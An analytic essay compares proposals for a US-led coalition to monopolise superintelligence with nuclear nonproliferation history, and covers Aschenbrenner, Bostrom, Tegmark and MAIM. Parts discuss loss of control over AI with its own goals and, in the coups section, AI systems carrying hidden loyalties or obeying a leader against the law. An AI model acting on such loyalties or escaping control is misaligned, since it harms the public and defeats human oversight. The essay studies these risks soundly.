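# Should a US-led coalition enforce nonproliferation of superintelligence after winning the AI race?

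## Before 2024: the nuclear monopoly and the idea of a decisive lead

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that if a US-led coalition builds superintelligence before its rivals, it should stop other countries from building their own. He proposed offering those countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build it, and using American power to enforce the agreement.

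Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish it from artificial general intelligence, which would match the most competent humans on most such tasks. Superintelligence could follow soon after artificial general intelligence if there is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress that occurs when AI systems do AI research. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of one. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of learned numbers, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. A nonproliferation regime is the set of rules, inspections, incentives and penalties that keeps a dangerous technology from spreading. The best-known example is nuclear,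 and Aschenbrenner modeled his own proposal on the Quebec Agreement and Atoms for Peace.

### Britain, partner and then outsider

On 19 August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill approved the Quebec Agreement, which pooled American and British work on the atomic bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against third parties or tell them anything about the work without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would sit in Washington and allocate scarce materials. The terms were uneven. Scientists could share research freely, but sharing information about large plants needed special arrangements, and Churchill gave up any claim to postwar industrial gains beyond what the American president considered fair.

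The partnership ended soon after the war. In August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually known as the McMahon Act. Section 10, as printed in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed restricted data abroad in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act took effect on 1 January 1947. According to UK Defence Journal, the Quebec Agreement had turned out to be a commitment of the Roosevelt administration only.

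A week later a small committee of British ministers decided to build a British bomb. *What's the Context?* (2022), an essay by the British government's historians, reports that they knew the country could not afford it and that the spending ministers did not attend. Britain tested its first device on 3 October 1952, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. Washington had cut Britain off because officials worried about spies after a scandal in Canada and hoped to use the monopoly as leverage over Moscow. Britain might have gone ahead even without the cutoff, since Churchill told Parliament in November 1945 that he took the matter as agreed. Still, the episode is an awkward precedent for any AI coalition in which one member holds the technology. A president's promise bound neither his successor nor Congress, and the ally they shut out had scientists who had worked on the bomb and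 knew how to start again.

### The Baruch Plan

While the Truman administration was shutting out Britain, it was also offering to give up the bomb. In March 1946, a committee led by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and a panel led by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's leading thinker. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the two groups left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan at the United Nations, and Baruch added penalties.

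Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), listed five offences, from possessing a bomb illegally to running a dangerous project without a licence. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment for them. He argued that punishment had to be fast because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

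Much of the dispute was over who would go first. Under Baruch's terms, other countries would accept the Authority's control and its inspectors first. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the full know-how only after that system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban first, verification afterwards and no change to the veto. According to an Eisenhower Library paper on ICAAD's site, the Soviet proposal required all existing bombs to be destroyed within three months of ratification. Baruch's order would have opened the Soviet Union to inspection while the United States still held the only bombs, and Gromyko's would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

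On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune article reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on papers from Stalin's own files, Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, publicly condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. But the Americans never tested Soviet intentions very hard. The Department of Energy's historians found that officials considered no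 concessions on the overall proposal, and *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes Oppenheimer dismissing it as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Nobody can know whether a more generous offer would have succeeded, but a country with the only bombs and most of the votes failed to get its main rival to accept inspection first. Baruch was at least offering to surrender the weapon eventually, an offer that a coalition keeping superintelligence for itself would not be making.

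### From monopoly to treaty

The American monopoly lasted 49 months, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had predicted that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They were about right, partly because of Soviet espionage.

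In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different trade, Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share civilian nuclear know-how with countries that promised not to build weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957 to oversee nuclear activity, without the ownership that Baruch had wanted for his Authority. By then, Summerscales notes, uranium had proved far more abundant than people had believed in 1946, and controlling the mines was no longer realistic. Some of the civilian help ended up in weapons programs, including, according to Summerscales, those of France, India and Pakistan. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Hatz, in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, credits the program with helping to create the IAEA and the norms of nuclear cooperation, but says it sped up proliferation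 in some cases.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, turned this trade into a general rule. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. They keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and every member, including the five powers that had tested a weapon before 1967, undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. About 190 states belong. Nine states have the bomb:

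| State | First test | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Recognized nuclear power, original member |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | Recognized nuclear power, original member |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Recognized nuclear power, original member |
| France | 1960 | Recognized nuclear power, joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Recognized nuclear power, joined in 1992 |
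| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

South Africa also built six bombs, and gave them up around the time it joined the treaty in 1991. President John Kennedy had warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, so by that standard the record is good. The treaty is not the only reason, because American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to build their own weapons. The promise to disarm has been kept less well. The United States and the Soviet Union kept adding to their arsenals for years after signing.

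The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together because neither wanted more nuclear states. Five powers already had the bomb by 1968, so no monopolist imposed the treaty. The United States had tried to settle the matter while it alone had the bomb, through the Baruch Plan, but the plan failed. So nuclear history includes no case in which one state or alliance held a technology alone and kept everyone else from getting it.

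### What inspectors can count

Nuclear controls have worked as well as they have because a bomb needs material that people must mine and process in large plants. Planners in 1946 reasoned that nobody could build a bomb without uranium, however much they knew. When uranium turned out to be common, the bottleneck became the plants that enrich it or extract plutonium from used fuel, because these plants are expensive and hard to hide. Baruch had already seen that inspectors' work would be easier if only the Authority could lawfully run such plants, since finding anyone else running one would be a warning in itself. Satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling later let states monitor one another from a distance.

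Advanced AI chips resemble this material, and their supply is even more concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The few factories that make the chips are enormous, and the data centres that use them are also conspicuous. Belfield projected that the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of the biggest nuclear power plants.

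Theft of model weights is harder to detect than theft of plutonium, because copying a file leaves the original in place, while the owner of plutonium can find a loss by weighing what remains. Belfield reported that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Governments are more capable thieves than either. A participant in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, wrote that a country needs reactors and fissile material to cheat on a nuclear pact, but might need only some stolen thumb drives to cheat on an AI pact. The country would still need chips to run the stolen model on a large scale, so chip controls would still have some effect.

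Better algorithms would erode that as well. A new training method reduces the number of chips a given capability requires, and a researcher can carry it in their head. Belfield accepts that large algorithmic gains would make the case for his chip-based institutions much weaker. Hatz adds that AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but they have no comparable measure of how dangerous a model is.

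### Bostrom's path from a lead to a singleton

If the nuclear monopoly gave the United States so little control, a lead in AI would have to be a different kind of lead to do better. Bostrom, who was then at Oxford, explained in *Superintelligence* (2014) how it could be. He began with the takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and expressed its speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

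Optimization power is the skilled effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first people supply most of the effort, but past a crossover point the system supplies most of it, so each gain adds to the effort behind the next one. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster if it falls. In one of Bostrom's worked examples with falling recalcitrance, a system that had been doubling in capability every 18 months doubles again 7.5 months after the crossover and is a thousand times more capable less than 18 months after it. Bostrom meant these figures as an illustration and admitted that nobody knew how recalcitrance would behave.

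Bostrom then compared the length of a takeoff with the length of a typical lead. In six strategic technologies of the Cold War, the second superpower trailed the first by one to sixty months. If a takeoff lasts many years, a follower that close will be well into its own takeoff before the leader finishes, and nobody will get far ahead. If it lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before the follower begins. Even a follower only slightly behind in time could be far behind in capability, because the leader's growth is steepest near the end. Bostrom called the possible result a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate every rival, including nuclear-armed ones.

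Anyone who used a decisive lead to suppress all competitors would create a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. Either a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. A singleton could end arms races and other failures of coordination between states. But if it went bad, the whole civilization would go bad with it, and no healthier state would exist to overtake it or take in its emigrants. A coalition that permanently prevented everyone else from building superintelligence would have much of a singleton's power to prevent threats to its supremacy.

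The frontrunner might also decline to use its advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* retells Bostrom's argument from the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The United States could have threatened the Soviet Union with a nuclear first strike and carried it out if necessary, as the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell urged. Or it could have used its monopoly to build a world government, of which the Baruch Plan was a mild version. It imposed neither. Bostrom reasoned that human leaders rarely risk everything they have for an even chance of doubling it, and that they also have to worry about factions on their own side. Destroying some twenty Soviet cities would also have been a human and moral horror, and the public might not have supported it.

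Caution, internal disagreements and the prospect of killing many people helped restrain the United States in the 1940s, but they might not restrain an AI system with its own goals. A coalition of governments would still be cautious and divided, but superintelligence might allow it to disarm a rival without killing anyone. American restraint is therefore only weak evidence of how a coalition would behave with a less deadly and more reliable weapon.

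Researchers disagree about whether such a weapon is possible. In a guest reply for Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a strong objection to the idea that a lone company could gain a decisive lead, but a much weaker one for the United States and its allies, who start with a large share of the world economy. The political scientist James Fearon raises a doubt that applies to them too. According to Rendall and colleagues, he holds that countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile missiles even against a superintelligent opponent. Others expect espionage to erase any lead. The decisive strategic advantage and the fast takeoff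 it depends on are still conjecture, but rivals may act on the possibility anyway. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a groundless fear of a disarming strike could make states quicker to attack in a crisis. In 2025, proponents of MAIM, a form of deterrence by threatened sabotage, compared the standoff they expected over AI to the nuclear one.

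## 2024: Aschenbrenner's proposed deal and whether its promises could be trusted

Aschenbrenner made his proposal in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length series of essays. He imagined two groups of countries. In the inner group, the United States and its closest allies would pool their scientists, chips and factories to build superintelligence, as in the Quebec Agreement. *IV. The Project* contains most of the terms. There he proposes including Britain for the AI company Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their role in chipmaking, and NATO and other democratic allies for their industry.

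Aschenbrenner proposes that the coalition offer the rest of the world a deal similar to Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries, including non-democracies, and promise not to use it offensively against them. In exchange, these countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept limits on dual-use (civilian and military) applications. The coalition would make the offer to China and other adversaries only once it was clear that the United States would win, and would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs. He expects them to accept because they will know they have lost. American power would back the deal, as he believes it backs nuclear nonproliferation. The coalition would stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist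 groups from using superintelligence to hold the world hostage, and would develop tools to shut down dangerous systems that escaped from other countries' careless projects.

Aschenbrenner leaves several terms unspecified, including which benefits the coalition would share, what would count as a breach, and how long the ban would last. The promise of noninterference is also hard to reconcile with enforcement. To check that China had no secret project, someone would have to look inside Chinese data centres, and Beijing would probably regard that as interference.

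### Why the lead comes before the deal

Aschenbrenner bases his military claim on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's in 1991. If the intelligence explosion is fast, a few months might be enough. He thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable an enemy's nuclear forces.

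The Gulf War is weak support for Aschenbrenner's argument. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition bombed its army for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The coalition also aimed only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Even after it won, it was hard to keep Iraq from building forbidden weapons. That took years of UN inspections, and in 2003 the United States invaded over weapons that turned out not to exist.

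Aschenbrenner rejects an early treaty because a country could gain too much by cheating. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have overwhelmed the other with a secret crash program. In a world with no nuclear weapons, a country that secretly built a few could dominate everyone else. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would carry the same risk, since a country that cheated and built it a few months early might gain a decisive advantage. Every government would know this and suspect the others.

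Once the coalition has superintelligence, anyone who breaks the deal has less to gain, because they would be starting late against an opponent that could respond. This is the best reason for winning first and negotiating afterwards. But this deterrent works only while the coalition stays well ahead, so the coalition has a reason to keep building just when it might want to slow down.

Aschenbrenner also wants the lead so that the coalition can slow down. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. A two-month lead would allow neither. But it is doubtful that a government would use its lead this way. The United States kept working on the atomic bomb after it learned that Germany was nowhere near one. Leaders would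 also need to know they were ahead and believe the lead would last, and in the late 1950s many Americans feared a missile gap when their country was ahead.

### The forecast and the recommendation

Aschenbrenner writes in this chapter that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive." He expects the US government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He predicts that the leading companies would merge into it more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He does not think this requires formal nationalization, since the companies might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

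Aschenbrenner's recommendations are separate from his forecast, so a reader can accept the forecast and reject the deal. He wants the government to start early, protect the model weights from spies, build the alliance and make the offer to other countries, and he describes the alliance and the offer as still uncertain. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds his dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

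Early critics on AI forums complained that predicting a race was hard to separate in practice from encouraging one, because officials who read that a race is inevitable may start one. Others replied that there is nothing wrong with alarming claims if they are correct. Both points are fair, but the critics have the better case on treaties and pauses. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on there being no alternative, yet he dismisses them quickly.

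### Amodei's entente and Altman's coalition

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a similar plan that he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority while sharing the benefits of AI with more and more countries. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the lead, though he offered the strategy only as his current guess.

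Amodei asks for more than Aschenbrenner does, because countries that want the benefits would have to support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. He also hopes that AI will carry uncensored information into autocracies and help dissidents there. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomed this plan. In Corr's version, Beijing would get the benefits if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India, and AI would then defeat Chinese censorship so that citizens could build a movement for democratic reform. Corr's account would give Chinese leaders strong reason to refuse the deal.

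Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference is easier for a dictatorship to accept, but it might also force the coalition to stand by while a dictator entrenched his rule. Aschenbrenner warns that perfectly obedient robot police and soldiers could permanently free a dictator from the risk of coups and rebellions. Limits on dual-use AI would help only if they covered policing, which most governments consider an internal affair.

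Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had made a milder case in *The Washington Post* on 25 July 2024. He told readers that the choice was between a democratic AI and an authoritarian one, and that "there is no third option", as Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, reported. According to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition" and gave it four tasks:

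- protect model weights and training data from hackers
- build many more data centres and power plants
- settle the rules for exports and foreign investment
- create global institutions, perhaps like the IAEA or ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses

None of these tasks requires a rival to stop building, and Altman had no plan for what would follow a victory. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* describes a general undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman came closer to proposing a bargain in July 2026, when he called for a US-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

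### A race that both sides might lose

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the entente is a delusion. He called the AGI race a "suicide race", which everyone loses if anyone finishes, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. The reason, in his view, is that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the West races, he argued, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners. Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, pointed out that Aschenbrenner himself calls controlling much smarter AI an unsolved technical problem and admits that failure could easily be catastrophic.

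Aschenbrenner would reply that the lead buys time to solve the control problem. He talks about holding back for six months of a two-year lead. Tegmark thinks humanity could wait another couple of decades for AGI and lose little, because "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help people with specific goals, could supply most of the benefits in the meantime. No realistic lead is long enough if control takes decades, but if very capable AI systems could solve it with a year of intensive work, a two-year lead could decide whether anyone gets that year.

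One commenter under Tegmark's post suggested that the real disagreement between the two sides is over whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Another objected that refusing to race is not enough, because stopping everyone else requires an agreement, and agreements on nuclear weapons and the climate have gone badly. Aschenbrenner makes the same complaint about climate treaties.

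Under Tegmark's plan, each country would adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety before releasing AGI, or before even developing it if it might prove uncontrollable. The United States and China would then jointly strong-arm the rest of the world into doing the same. His plan also ends with powerful states imposing a ban on weaker ones, but the two rivals enforcing it would have accepted the ban themselves before either had superintelligence. This is fairer than Aschenbrenner's plan, but it requires more trust between the United States and China than Aschenbrenner thinks they will ever have.

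### What would bind the winner

If the coalition wins and can control what it has built, nobody can make it keep its promises to share the benefits and leave other countries alone. This follows from Aschenbrenner's own claim about military power, because the more decisive the coalition's advantage, the less anyone else can do about a broken promise. He writes that it will be hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition, and that he hopes the winner will let very different values flourish. That depends on the character of whoever is in charge, and later leaders might not keep the coalition's promises, just as Roosevelt's promises to Britain were not kept after his death.

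The coalition might keep its promises because sharing the benefits could take little extra work. An AI system that has designed a vaccine for one country has in effect designed it for all of them. Allies that make chips and machinery could also demand guarantees while the coalition still needs their factories. A reply to Aschenbrenner, *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing*, argues for sharing some of the power over the most capable systems as well as the benefits. A country with a veto over how the coalition uses a system does not have to rely on goodwill. But the coalition can make its promises more believable only by giving up some of its freedom to act alone, and if China had a veto, the coalition would no longer have the unrivaled power that Aschenbrenner wants it to use for enforcement.

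AI's peaceful uses are also hard to separate from its dangerous ones. Atoms for Peace had the same problem with nuclear technology, and an AI system that can design vaccines contains a great deal of knowledge about pathogens. The coalition would therefore probably share finished products or supervised access and keep the model weights to itself. It could cut off either at any time, and a country that had closed its own projects in exchange would have no replacement. The losers may sign because, as Aschenbrenner argues, they will have no better option, but that gives them no reason to believe the coalition's promises. A government that did not believe them would have more reason to sabotage the leader before it won.

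### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Citizens of the coalition's own countries would need protection too. Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge because he thinks the head of a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the US government without the staff's help, since AI would have replaced most of them. He would rather rely on the Constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, which have checked the American state for more than two centuries. He notes that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them, probably a reference to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

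This is a strong argument against private control, but generals can refuse an order only if the government still needs generals. The obedient robot army that would protect a dictator from coups would also let an American president carry out an order that the generals refused.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought developed this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power has always needed many people to cooperate, but AI that can replace soldiers and officials removes that need. They describe three dangers. Leaders might deploy AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone might build secret loyalties into systems that later spread through the government and armed forces. A few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, which a single secret national project would make much more likely.

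They recommend that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest systems. A government project could do all of this if someone insisted on it early. Aschenbrenner suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials and expects allies to provide "helpful checks and balances". These safeguards would be useful while the project was being built, but once a leader commanded the AI systems, allies could stop an abuse only if they had some technical control over them. Amodei has since voiced a similar fear about too few "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder.

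### Countries that never agreed

The United States, the rest of NATO, Japan and South Korea have roughly a seventh of the world's people. The other six-sevenths would live under a rule they had no part in making. Even inside the coalition, the public has given little consent. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their systems. Tegmark, too, thinks all of humanity should have a say in its own future.

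Aschenbrenner's supporters can reasonably reply that a country rushing to build superintelligence it cannot control also endangers everyone else without their permission. Other countries may be entitled to stop it, just as a town may stop someone from storing explosives in a block of flats. But this reasoning applies equally to the coalition's own project, so it supports a rule against dangerous projects much better than a rule that only one group may have superintelligence.

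The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, but its members chose to join, may withdraw, and got a promise of eventual disarmament in return. Aschenbrenner would make his offer to China once refusing had become pointless, and he sets no date or condition for ending the monopoly. A signature in those circumstances would be weak evidence of consent. Negotiating earlier, while China could still realistically refuse, would produce better evidence, but the coalition would not yet have the advantage his plan depends on.

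### The case for spreading the technology

Some critics would prefer that nobody had a monopoly. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a defence of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies are skilled and can easily steal from most technology companies. He said closure would probably leave a few large companies and America's adversaries with the best models, while universities and small businesses went without. He thought that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold bad actors in check.

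Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had offered another alternative in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic and "acc" for acceleration. Societies would speed up the development of technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software. People who can better protect themselves have less need for a central power to do it, and a bad central power can do less damage.

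Aschenbrenner replies in a footnote that open release would give the Chinese Communist Party free access to American superintelligence, which it could run on a larger scale and with less caution. It would also put new weapons of mass destruction within reach of every rogue state and terrorist group. This is a strong answer to Zuckerberg, because greater computing power may help a government catch hackers but would not necessarily save a city from an engineered virus that one group released before anyone had a vaccine. It is a weaker answer to Buterin, who wants defences to come first. Aschenbrenner wants to use superintelligence to protect infrastructure and guard against biological attack, but he would leave that work to the coalition.

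The dispute continued in July 2026. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg was presenting widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, while Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build powerful open-weight models. Amodei did not support a blanket ban on open models, and Aschenbrenner had not wanted one in 2024 either. Aschenbrenner expected companies to keep releasing models a couple of years behind the best, which would spread the benefits widely. That compromise works for ordinary AI, but a model two years behind the best superintelligence might still be superintelligence, in which case his own nonproliferation regime would have to forbid its release.

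## 2025: whether rivals would let one side win, and two alternatives

Aschenbrenner's coalition would offer its deal only once it had clearly won, so his plan works only if China does nothing drastic while it is losing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024), which came out in January 2025, argued that a country in China's position might well attack first.

They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence will give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. These two beliefs make racing look necessary. But a government that holds the first belief and is falling behind will expect its nuclear weapons to stop protecting it once the leader finishes, so it has to act before then. All-out nuclear war would be no better than losing, but a limited attack on data centres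 or chip factories, by hackers or with conventional missiles, might seem less risky than waiting.

Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to strike first. His remedy is a long lead, because he thinks a tight race is the most dangerous. But a country with no hope of catching up may have the most reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid provoking its rival. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no need to race it. The leader might keep its project secret, which would be hard because the project needs so many chips and so much power. Or the rival might think it could still win, but then the race is close and the leader has no months to spare for safety. China could eliminate the lead by stealing the model weights, but if it is unable to steal them, it has more reason to use force.

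There is little evidence that governments would behave this way. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but players in a game have little to lose. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, then let it go ahead. That is some reason to expect restraint, although China's first bombs could not have disarmed the United States, and rivals would fear superintelligence because it might disarm them.

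The paper's other two warnings concern what happens if nobody attacks. A lead becomes decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up, which also leaves researchers the least time to work out how to control it. If they do keep control, the few people in charge could still stage a coup.

### When a rival would take the deal

Whether a rival accepts a deal or turns to sabotage depends on how far it trusts the coalition and on how well it thinks sabotage would work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that China values a promise that the coalition keeps at 60 and one that it breaks at 0. Successful sabotage is worth 50, and failed sabotage, which would bring retaliation, is worth −20. China thinks the coalition will keep its word with probability p and that sabotage would succeed with probability q. It accepts the deal if

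60p ≥ 50q − 20(1 − q)

| Chance that sabotage succeeds (q) | Average value of sabotage | Trust needed to accept the deal (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | −6 | None |

In the last row, China would accept even a worthless promise, because sabotage would probably fail and leave it worse off. Its opinion of the coalition's honesty can be the same in every row. So in this model, if a rival accepts after a clear victory, we can infer that it is weak but not whether it trusts the winner.

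The example also shows a problem with Aschenbrenner's timing. He would make the offer when q was already low. The dangerous period comes earlier, when sabotage would probably work and China has no offer to weigh against it. An offer at that stage would need a lot of trust, and China would know that nothing could force the coalition to keep its promise later.

### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

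All this assumes that superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors, tiny drones, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. James Fearon argues against this view in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

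A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could estimate the odds of success. The defender could also deploy decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and send orders using random codes printed on paper. Near-perfect missile defence would push countries towards other ways of delivering a bomb. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate country could even smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory in advance.

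He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction won by whichever side will run the greater risk. Before nuclear weapons, conflict between major powers was more like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could expect to win. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its bombs make it very hard to invade. By the same reasoning, even a coalition with superintelligence and enormous wealth could not send troops into China to shut down a data centre.

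Fearon has the easier case to prove, because deterrence survives if even a few warheads do. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes a similar point: even if miniature drones jammed missile launchers, dozens of warheads might still be ready to fire. But Fearon's countermeasures take time. A paper on OpenAI's website describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times faster. Before the last of America's newest nuclear submarines had made its first deployment, sensors would be decades ahead of what the submarines' designers had planned for. A leader that struck before its rival adapted would face the old defences. Some of the countermeasures, such as hiding bombs in foreign cities, are also alarming in themselves.

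If Fearon is right, the coalition could still impose a ban on countries without nuclear weapons, but it would need the consent of China and Russia. If Aschenbrenner is right, those two countries have a strong reason to attack before the coalition finishes. An article from the Institute for Law & AI describes much the same dilemma: either the winner of the race does not get to rule the world, or the race endangers everyone, whoever wins. The coalition could even face both problems, since its rivals might attack out of fear of a disarming strike that it could not carry out.

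### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists wanted to use that fear. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicted that China would not "sit idle waiting to accept the US's dictates" while an American project raced ahead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected rivals to sabotage any project that threatened to dominate them, and they thought the prospect of sabotage could keep everyone from trying to dominate. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

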